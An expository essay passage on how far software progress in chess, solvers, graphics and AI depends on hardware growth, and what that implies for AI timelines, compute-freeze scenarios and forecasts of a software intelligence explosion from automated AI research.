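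The larger problem is that compute can "explain" gains it did not cause. If compute and algorithms both improve steadily, a line based on compute alone will fit almost perfectly, and so will a line based on the date. The calculation then attributes the gains from both to compute. Thompson and colleagues acknowledge that their figure implicitly includes "the algorithm changes needed to harness" more computing power.

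In chess, a rough estimate is that up to half of the rating gain associated with faster hardware may come from better programs that arrived at the same time. Ratings rose 242 points for ten times the compute, or about 73 points per doubling. Rebel 6, which stayed the same while its hardware improved, gained only 36 points per doubling. The share from better programs could be smaller, because doublings were worth more on the slow machines of earlier decades, and Deep Blue's designers expected 200 points from a tenfold increase in speed.

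Thompson and colleagues defend their causal interpretation by pointing to tests that engineers run. The US weather service, for example, can let a forecast that must finish in one hour run for two, to see what a machine twice as fast would produce. Organisations have also spent hundreds of millions of dollars on faster machines. The tests and the spending are good evidence that compute improves results, but they do not measure how much of the past improvement came from compute.

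The other finding, that steady gains in all five fields required exponential growth in compute, is more secure. The average error in three-day temperature forecasts fell from 5.8 °F in 1972 to 3.0 °F in 2017. Each tenfold increase in compute cut the error by a third of a degree, so this improvement took more than eight such increases. One reason is that doubling a model's resolution in all three dimensions takes eight times as much computation. When compute grows more slowly, this source of progress slows immediately.

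### Hanson's explanation for similar rates

Robin Hanson, the economist who had criticized Moravec's paper, thought in 2013 that hardware and algorithms improved at suspiciously similar rates. Large companies with huge factories make the hardware, while scattered specialists who copy one another make most of the algorithms. He considered four possible common causes:

- **Both are digital**, which allows formal reasoning. But many other digital technologies have improved much more slowly.
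- **Both depend on software tools.** Accounts of the two fields give such tools little of the credit.
- **Better algorithms drive hardware.** Hanson had not heard this from people in the field, though one reader objected that engineers can't lay out or inspect a modern chip without advanced software.
- **Better hardware drives algorithms.** There are always plenty of decent ideas, but many are hard to explore until computers become faster.

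He preferred the last one. If he was right, governments should fund hardware research ahead of algorithm research, because the algorithms will follow anyway.

The surveys give reason to doubt that hardware and algorithms have improved at similar rates. Among Sherry and Thompson's algorithm families, yearly gains range from nothing to over 1,000 percent, so there is no common rate that needs a common cause. In Hanson's examples, the hardware and algorithm gains look similar only when counted in powers of ten. In simulations of many bodies that attract one another, hardware brought a gain of 10<sup>7</sup> in thirty years, while algorithms brought 10<sup>10</sup>, a thousand times more.

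His explanation could still be right without the coincidence. Single processors had nearly stopped getting faster, while parallel hardware, which does many calculations at once, kept improving. He used his explanation to predict that parallel algorithms would keep improving as before, while those that work one step at a time would improve more slowly.

Neural networks fit the prediction. They run on parallel chips, and their software improved quickly after 2012. Linear programming fits too, since Bixby found that its algorithms improved greatly until 2004 and hardly at all in the years after. Mixed-integer solvers are a less clear case. By Bixby's figures, they became about 1.9 times faster each year from 1991 to 2007 and about 1.5 times faster each year in the following decade, so their progress slowed but still outpaced Moore's law.

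SAT solvers, by contrast, improved in competitions that give parallel computing no advantage, because they count the total time used by all processors. On industrial and handmade problems, the time needed fell by 13 percent a year from 2007 to 2009 and 36 percent a year from 2009 to 2011. The organisers changed computers in 2011, but Grace thought this could not account for the whole difference.

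Chess is a stronger counterexample. Between 2013 and 2021, Stockfish's software improved much faster than home processors did. A chess search is hard to divide among processors, so by Hanson's reasoning progress should have been slow. But Fishtest let the developers test their changes on many computers at once, so parallel hardware helped them improve a program that does not need it. This supports the general claim that cheap compute lets people try more ideas, but it makes Hanson's distinction between two kinds of algorithm a poor test of that claim.

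The history of textbook algorithms is harder to reconcile with his view. Researchers found 23 new algorithm families in the 1970s and improved 34 percent of those already known. Both figures fell in later decades, even though computers became much faster. Sherry and Thompson suggest that some algorithms had reached their theoretical limit, that the easy discoveries had already been made, or that researchers had turned to approximate methods. Whatever the reason, faster computers did not sustain the pace of discovery in this field, where most of the work is proving results.

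Hanson later added another possibility, that programmers already knew better algorithms but these had too much overhead for small machines. Sherry and Thompson's data are evidence against this as a general rule. They worked out the full number of steps for the first and last algorithms in 65 percent of the families, and found almost no increase in the constant factors that make a method slow on small problems. One exception is the Coppersmith–Winograd method for multiplying matrices, published in 1990, whose constants are so large that, as far as they knew, nobody had ever used it. The families they could not check may contain more such cases, and the count of steps ignores memory.

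Hanson's final prediction was that algorithmic progress would slow by a comparable amount once progress in parallel hardware slowed as well. Parallel chips were still improving in 2026, so this prediction remains untested.

### Which ideas win

Hanson's theory concerns how many ideas people find, while Richard Sutton, a pioneer of programs that learn by trial and error, was more interested in which ones last. In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), he concluded from 70 years of AI research that "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the most effective". Researchers usually plan as if their computers will stay the same, and on a fixed machine the best way to improve a program is often to build in what people know about the task. But over a slightly longer time the machines improve greatly, and a simple method that can use the extra compute, such as search or learning, overtakes the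 program built on human knowledge.

Stockfish's developers replaced handwritten rules with a network trained on billions of positions, and AlexNet beat systems that used hand-designed features. The depth buffer, which works the same way however the objects in a scene are arranged, replaced the clever sorting methods of the early 1970s.

Solvers don't fit Sutton's argument. Presolve and cutting planes come from human insight into the structure of a problem, and their advantage over plain branching grew as problems got harder. Graphics fits only partly, since path tracing began as a simple method that uses a lot of compute, but games could adopt it only after programmers found clever ways to avoid most of the work. Sutton was writing about AI, where nobody can fully write down what makes a photograph a picture of a cat, whereas optimisation problems can be stated exactly and mathematics continues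 to produce gains.

Sara Hooker, who called AlexNet's match with graphics chips a win in the "hardware lottery", argued in her 2020 essay on the subject that an idea can win by luck, because it suits the available chips and software tools, even if another idea is better. Losing ideas then look like failures, so few people work on them and no company designs a chip for them. In Sutton's account, by contrast, the winning ideas deserve to win, at least in the long run.

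A cross test can help tell these apart, because a lucky idea should lose its lead on a different kind of machine. MapleSat19 did, falling from first place on a 2019 computer to last among the new solvers on a 1999 one. The Transformer is a more important example, since it suits graphics chips much better than the LSTM does. But in small models it also needed only about an eighth as many operations, and that count doesn't depend on how well a chip handles them. Its fit with the hardware probably made it popular sooner, but doesn't explain its whole advantage. No test of existing methods can show how good the abandoned ones would have become with the same attention.

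### Whose gain is it?

Suppose an old method improves with more compute until it scores 50, and then stops improving. A new method scores 50 on the same machine, but on a computer a thousand times faster it scores 80. A cross test gives this result:

| | Old machine | New machine |
|---|---:|---:|
| Old method | 50 | 50 |
| New method | 50 | 80 |

Neither the new hardware nor the new software brings any gain alone, so the whole gain of 30 points comes from their interaction. One could credit all of it to software, because the new machine was useless without the new method, or with equally good reason to hardware, because the method was useless without the machine.

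Participants in a 2021 LessWrong discussion had this dispute about AI. One argued that hardware had contributed more than software, particularly if hardware also gets credit for the ideas that followed from it. Another asked whether any reasonable amount of compute would let an old method like alpha-beta search match AlphaGo, the program that beat a leading Go professional in 2016. The same participant asked whether Eliza, a 1960s program that turned a user's phrases into stock replies, could ever compete with a modern language model.

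A third participant answered with a model in which every algorithm has a useful range of compute. Within that range, more compute brings better results, and beyond it the returns fall steeply. Inside an old algorithm's range, old and new methods perform about equally well. New algorithms help partly by using compute more efficiently, but mainly by extending the range. On this view, software should get credit only for the efficiency gain and hardware for the rest, even though the new algorithm made the rest possible.

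The sceptic replied that this made research look too easy, as if someone always found the right algorithm soon after the compute for it became available. The sceptic also saw no reason to assume that very different algorithms would continue the same smooth curve.

The model fits the Transformer fairly well, since the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM was moderate in small models and seems to grow with compute. It fits the 1989 digit reader and chess on a 486 badly, because there the new method was much better even at compute levels well within the old method's range.

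The objection that some methods never catch up also has a simple mathematical form. Take two methods whose errors fall with compute *C* towards different limits:

old error = 2 + 10/√*C*

new error = 1 + 10/√*C*

| Compute used by the new method | Error | Compute the old method needs | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 25 | 3 | 100 | 4 |
| 64 | 2.25 | 1,600 | 25 |
| 100 | 2 | no amount is enough | infinite |

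Just below 100 units of compute, the gain can be arbitrarily large. A claim such as "software improved a millionfold" then depends more on where someone chose to measure than on how good the new method is. Eliza is an extreme case because extra compute doesn't improve it. Alpha-beta search is different, since in principle it plays any such game perfectly if it can search to the end. For Go, that would take far more compute than anyone could ever build, so in practice the result is the same.

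The dispute over credit matters less than it first seems, because a gain is hardware-enabled as long as the hardware was necessary for it. In the invented example, the 30-point gain needed both the faster machine and the new method, so it is hardware-enabled however people divide the credit.

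## What the answer implies for AI forecasts

Carl Shulman, a researcher who studies the long-term effects of AI, argued in 2021 that AI forecasts should give compute the most weight. Progress in AI depends on compute, research labour and time. Over the history of the field, compute had grown by many orders of magnitude and research labour by only a few. Shulman also credited compute with software gains that followed from better hardware.

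His argument affects how a forecast spreads the probability of a breakthrough across years, as well as the date it predicts. If AI improves mainly with compute, a breakthrough is most likely while companies are rapidly increasing their spending on chips. The chance in any given year falls once spending levels off and chips stop improving.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded a research institute on the dangers of AI, had started the discussion by attacking a forecast of this kind. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra had estimated how much compute it would take to train an AI that could transform the world, and when someone could afford it. Yudkowsky objected that the necessary compute depends on what researchers know, and nobody can predict their discoveries. One participant suggested that better software could change the hardware needed for human-level AI by more than 20 orders of magnitude, and much less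 predictably than hardware improves. Another pointed out that a research workforce of constant size still finds new algorithms, so slow growth in labour does not imply slow software progress.

Shulman replied that experiments such as the chess cross tests could separate the contributions of hardware and software, and that hardware's share was larger in most of them. That is true of language models, where compute grew far more than software efficiency. But mixed-integer solvers gained more from software, and a forecaster in 1990 could not have predicted from hardware trends how much clause learning would help SAT solvers.

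### Effective compute in a forecast

Many forecasters combine hardware and software into a single number called effective compute. They estimate how much compute an AI ability would require with today's software, then divide the remaining gap by the combined yearly growth of compute and software.

Cotra thought there was about an even chance that 10<sup>35</sup> FLOP would be enough for transformative AI with the algorithms of 2020. The largest training runs of that year used about 3 × 10<sup>23</sup>, which leaves a gap of 11.5 powers of ten. The waiting time is then

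years = 11.5 / (log<sub>10</sub> of yearly compute growth + log<sub>10</sub> of yearly software gain)

Training compute has grown roughly 4.5-fold a year. The table compares that pace with a world in which it stopped growing in 2020.

| Yearly software gain | Years if compute grows 4.5-fold a year | Years if compute stays fixed |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1.3-fold | 15 | 101 |
| 3-fold | 10 | 24 |
| 10-fold | 7 | 11.5 |

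The software rate matters a lot even while compute is growing. According to Epoch AI, Cotra's original median date was around 2050. The blogger Scott Alexander later argued that this may have been more than a decade too late because she had underestimated software progress. Her more recent estimate is probably in the 2030s.

The waiting times in the last column are based on the assumption that software would keep improving at the same rate without any growth in compute. If most software gains are hardware-enabled, that assumption is wrong and the waiting times are too short.

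### Two models of a compute freeze

In the usual model,

capability = *A* × *T*

where *A* is the quality of the software and *T* is training compute. Tenfold better software gives a tenfold gain at any fixed amount of compute. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, set out an extreme alternative:

capability = min(*A*, *T*) × *T*

In the invented example below, better software helps only while there is enough training compute to use it. Compute stops growing after the second period and starts growing again in the fifth.

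| Period | Training compute *T* | Software *A* | Usual model | Alternative |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 100 | 100 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 3 | 100 | 1,000 | 100,000 | 10,000 |
| 4 | 100 | 10,000 | 1 million | 10,000 |
| 5 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 10 million | 1 million |

Both models give the same capability until the freeze. In periods 3 and 4, software improves a hundredfold, which raises capability a hundredfold in the usual model and not at all in the alternative. In period 5, compute grows tenfold and software stays the same. Capability then rises tenfold in the usual model but a hundredfold in the alternative, because the larger machine can now use software that already existed.

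Someone in the alternative world who believed the usual model would credit compute with a tenfold gain in period 5 and new software with another tenfold gain, although nobody improved the software in that period. Measuring Transformers against LSTMs can lead to the same mistake.

Cunningham and colleagues say that the experiments on LSTMs and Transformers show conclusively that the usual model is wrong. That claim is too strong, because the tests used small models and extrapolated across five orders of magnitude. The alternative is also wrong if taken literally, since entrants in the nanoGPT speedrun made training 34 times faster on fixed hardware. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, a small model from 2025, also does much better than GPT-3 from 2020 on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, with about the same training compute. Epoch AI estimates that this amounts to a software gain of 2- to 5-fold a year,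 though part of the gain may come from training on text that larger models wrote.

The real effect of a freeze probably lies between the two models. If the only improvements to continue were of the kind that Gundlach and colleagues found equally useful at all sizes, software would improve by about 9 percent a year. Patel and Han's tests, which included better training text, suggest 57 percent a year at a small, fixed amount of compute. Both figures are well below the threefold yearly gain that many forecasts use.

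Researchers might also change what they look for. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that today's algorithms may suit large training runs because growing compute gave people a reason to develop such algorithms and the means to test them. In a long freeze, researchers would have more reason to look for methods that make better use of small runs, as university laboratories already do to some extent. Past dependence on scale would then be a poor guide to what is possible. No one knows how many such methods remain, but the speedrun and the late improvements to Stockfish show that people can find many when they try.

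### If compute grows more slowly

Compute growth is unlikely to stop completely, but shortages of chips, electricity or money could slow it. Local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 US data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026, but the world's total AI computing capacity was still doubling about every seven months.

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, estimated what a slowdown would do to METR's time horizon. This is the length of task, in the time a skilled person needs, that an AI system completes half the time. It doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. In their model the horizon depends on effective compute, and software improves at the rate

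d*A*/d*t* ∝ *A*<sup>1−*β*</sup> × *E*<sup>*λ*</sup>

where *E* is the compute used for experiments. The exponent *λ* measures how much extra experiments help, and *β* measures how much harder new ideas become to find as software improves. If *E* keeps growing steadily, the growth rate of software settles at *λ*/*β* times the growth rate of *E*. Halving the growth rate of compute therefore halves the growth rate of software, and the time horizon also grows half as fast.

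One forecast applies this dependence on hardware to OpenAI's own spending projections, in which compute growth slows from about 2028. AI systems would then complete month-long tasks with 50 percent reliability in 2033, compared with 2029 if the past trend continued. For 80 percent reliability, the delay is seven years. Harder milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress they need falls in the slow period.

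In this forecast, Whitfill and colleagues assume the link between compute and software rather than demonstrate it. Software progress in their model depends on experiments alone, so software gains are hardware-enabled by assumption. When they added human researchers, halving compute growth reduced the growth of the time horizon by about 45 percent instead of 50. But they did not consider AI systems taking over the research, and they say their model rules out an acceleration driven by software alone.

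One test of part of the model used two families of language models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, each trained at several sizes with much the same recipe. The time horizon rose with training compute at a similar rate in both families, as the usual model predicts. If the differences between the two recipes depended strongly on scale, the rates should have differed. However, both families are modern Transformers, so the test could not detect a gain like the one from LSTMs to Transformers. The benefit of extra compute also seemed to level off slightly in the largest models. Allowing for that increases the forecast delay for week-long tasks from two years to seven.

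In this model, software would keep improving even if experimental compute stopped growing entirely. If both exponents are 1, a fixed amount of experimental compute improves software by the same absolute amount each year. Software that had been tripling annually would be 2.1 times as good after one year of fixed compute and 6.5 times as good after five, compared with 243 times as good after five years if compute had kept growing.

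### Better models without larger training runs

In 2025 and 2026, the most capable language models improved while the compute used to train them hardly grew, which provided a partial test. Epoch AI's researchers estimate that GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, probably took less training compute than GPT-4.5 from earlier that year. GPT-5 also used about a fifth as much as Grok 4, a similarly capable model xAI had released a month before.

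A fivefold saving repeated every month would compound to 244-million-fold in a year, which is absurd. Anson Ho noted in the Epoch AI newsletter that the comparison with Grok 4 may not reflect real software progress. The two companies may have had different methods and data all along. The comparison with GPT-4.5 is more informative because one company trained both models.

GPT-5 is evidence against the strict alternative model, in which better software could have made up for a smaller training run only if earlier runs had left compute unused. It is much weaker evidence against the general claim that software gains need hardware, because OpenAI's total research compute was growing quickly, and only about a tenth of its 2024 spending on research compute went to final training runs.

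A smaller model can also benefit from the compute used to train a larger one, as DistilBERT did. Ho thought there was some chance that OpenAI had partly distilled its reasoning model o3 from GPT-4.5, that is, trained it on the larger model's answers. Distillation greatly reduces the compute needed for an existing ability, but it does not by itself produce a model better than the best large one. A forecaster who counted it as an ordinary gain in effective compute would therefore expect too much from the next training run.

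No leading laboratory has had to improve its models while all its compute stayed fixed. Progress in 2025 showed that models can keep improving when final training runs temporarily stop growing, but a general shortage of chips would also limit experiments.

### Can software accelerate on its own?

So far, people have done the research that improves AI software. In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) ask what would happen if AI systems could do all of it. Better software would let the same chips run more automated researchers, who would improve the software further. But the easiest improvements would run out first, leaving harder ones.

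They illustrate this with one automated researcher who writes one paper a month. The first two papers double the software's efficiency, so the same chips can then run two researchers. The pace of later doublings depends on how quickly the number of papers needed for each one increases.

| Doubling | Papers needed, tripling each time | Months | Papers needed, rising by half each time | Months |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
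| First | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Second | 6 | 3 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Third | 18 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 1.1 |

If the number triples, progress slows. If it rises by only half, each doubling takes three quarters as long as the one before, and infinitely many doublings would fit into eight months. Physical limits would eventually stop this, but Eth and Davidson see no reason to think those limits lie just above human ability.

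The effect of extra researchers relative to that of harder problems can be summarized by *r*, the number of times software doubles when the total research done so far doubles. Each software doubling takes 2<sup>1/*r* − 1</sup> times as long as the last, which is 35 percent longer if *r* = 0.7 and 37 percent less time if *r* = 3. Software progress speeds up by itself only if *r* is above 1.

Central estimates of *r* from past data are 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming, 1.4 for image recognition and 3.5 for SAT solvers. After allowing for improvements that these figures leave out, Eth and Davidson put *r* for AI software at about 1 to 4. But hardware was improving throughout the periods behind these estimates, so they lowered the range to about 0.5 to 2 for a world with fixed hardware, choosing the size of the correction by judgement rather than measurement. The lower range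 extends well below the threshold, so how far software gains depend on hardware can determine whether the model predicts an acceleration or a slowdown.

Software could improve dramatically within a year even if *r* were below 1. If automation first cut the doubling time to one month, software would improve about 30-fold in under a year with *r* = 0.7, and progress would slow after that.

### Do experiments and training runs set the pace?

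Even if automated researchers were abundant, the chips for their experiments would be limited. How much this matters depends on how easily extra thinking can replace experiments, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution, *σ*. At *σ* = 0, research labour and chips are useful only in fixed proportions. Above 1, a large enough supply of one can make up for a shortage of the other. The table shows research output when both inputs start at 1 with equal weight and only labour grows.

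| Research labour | Output, *σ* = 0 | Output, *σ* = 0.5 | Output, *σ* = 2 |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 10 | 1 | 1.8 | 4.3 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 2.0 | 266 |
| 1 million | 1 | 2.0 | about 250,000 |

With *σ* = 0.5, even unlimited labour can only double the output. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to estimate *σ* for leading AI companies. In their basic model, labour and compute were strong substitutes, which would allow an acceleration. When they accounted for the rising cost of experiments at the scale of the largest models, the estimate fell to about 0, which would prevent one. They had little data on research compute and wages, so the main lesson is that the answer depends on which experiments researchers need.

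Eth and Davidson reply that as software becomes more efficient, each experiment takes less compute, so the same chips can run more of them. They add that researchers can learn about large models from small ones. OpenAI, for example, predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its compute. They also argue that automated researchers could plan experiments more carefully, stop unpromising ones early, and work on things that need little compute, such as better instructions for an existing model.

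The strongest objection is that some methods are useful only in large models. According to Epoch AI, training a model to reason step by step would probably have been a waste of time with GPT-2 but became very important at the scale of GPT-4 and GPT-5. Eth and Davidson concede the related point that researchers used to find a fresh supply of easy discoveries at each new scale as hardware grew, and that they would lose this supply if hardware stayed fixed.

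Training time is another limit, since a leading model can take months to train. Eth and Davidson answer that researchers could use part of each efficiency gain to train faster. A 30-fold gain could cut a training run to a third of its length and still leave a tenfold gain for a better model. They expect training time to delay an acceleration but not prevent it.

Ho's 2026 assessment for Epoch AI also raised a problem with the estimates of *r* themselves. They attribute efficiency gains to research effort, but those gains may have come from using a few old inventions, such as the Transformer, in ever larger training runs. If so, adding researchers would produce less progress than the estimates imply. But the estimates also assume that software improves threefold a year, and Ho's guess of tenfold would raise them considerably. He was inclined to doubt a runaway acceleration because he expected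 strong compute bottlenecks, but still gave about a 15 percent chance to software improving by five orders of magnitude in a year.

Better training data may be the best way around these bottlenecks. Ho thought automated researchers might make rapid progress by building better practice tasks for other models. Such gains may depend less on the size of the training run, although choosing the data still takes compute.

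### What the latest measurements suggest

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) separates two quantities that *r* combines, the share of research tasks AI can do at all and the amount of work it does per unit of run-time compute. Both have to improve quickly. If AI can do only some of the tasks, people slow down the rest. If it can do every task but inefficiently, the fixed supply of chips is spread over more tasks without doing more work in total.

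The central estimate for the first condition is 3.45, and the condition holds for any value above 1. Efficiency is much closer to the threshold. It grew about 2.5-fold a year while research staff grew about 2.4-fold, a ratio of 1.07. Both conditions held in 49 percent of simulations that varied all the uncertain inputs, but Tadepalli warns against treating this as the probability of an acceleration. Efficiency was the tighter constraint in 80 percent of the simulations, which is a more robust result.

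The central estimate of 1.07 would fall to the threshold if just 7 percent of the yearly growth in efficiency, measured on a logarithmic scale, had depended on growing compute. Tadepalli's model leaves out compute for experiments and training, so it cannot show whether that happened. If efficiency grew faster, as some estimates suggest, a much larger share of the growth could have depended on compute before the ratio fell to the threshold.

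AI companies have begun to publish their own figures on how much AI speeds up their research. Cunningham and colleagues collected several of them:

- Anthropic's engineers merged about eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024.
- In a survey of Anthropic's staff, people estimated that the company's Claude Mythos Preview model made them about four times as productive.
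- When Anthropic compared research decisions, Mythos Preview did better than people 64 percent of the time, up from 50 percent for its models of 2025.

More code does not mean proportionally more discoveries, and people are poor judges of their own productivity. In METR's survey, technical workers reported smaller gains, of 1.4 to 2 times. None of these figures measures how fast the software itself improves.

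Cunningham and colleagues used the fourfold figure for a rough calculation anyway. They measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 with its first coding agent. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 percent per point. They estimated that progress would accelerate by itself only if each point raised research productivity by at least 15 percent.

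On these numbers there was no self-sustaining acceleration, even with a generous figure for productivity. But the threshold assumes that software efficiency triples every year, and the calculation gives a different answer with other rates.

| Yearly software gain | Required rise in research productivity per point |
|---:|---:|
| 2.1-fold | 23% |
| 3-fold | 15% |
| 10-fold | 7% |

Nine percent would be enough if Ho's guess of tenfold is right, but far too little if the 2.1-fold figure from Gundlach and colleagues is. Much of that smaller gain also depended on training runs getting larger. The benefit per point is likely to rise as AI systems take over more of the research.

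An acceleration could also start and then stall. If AI can improve only some parts of the training process, the remaining parts limit the total gain, as Brooks argued about speeding up only the accidental tasks in programming. In METR's experiments with the nanoGPT speedrun, AI agents found improvements early with small budgets and then gained little from larger ones.

Automated research uses a lot of hardware too. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run AI coding systems had grown 100-fold in six months. As long as chips are scarce, compute that runs automated researchers is not available for their experiments.
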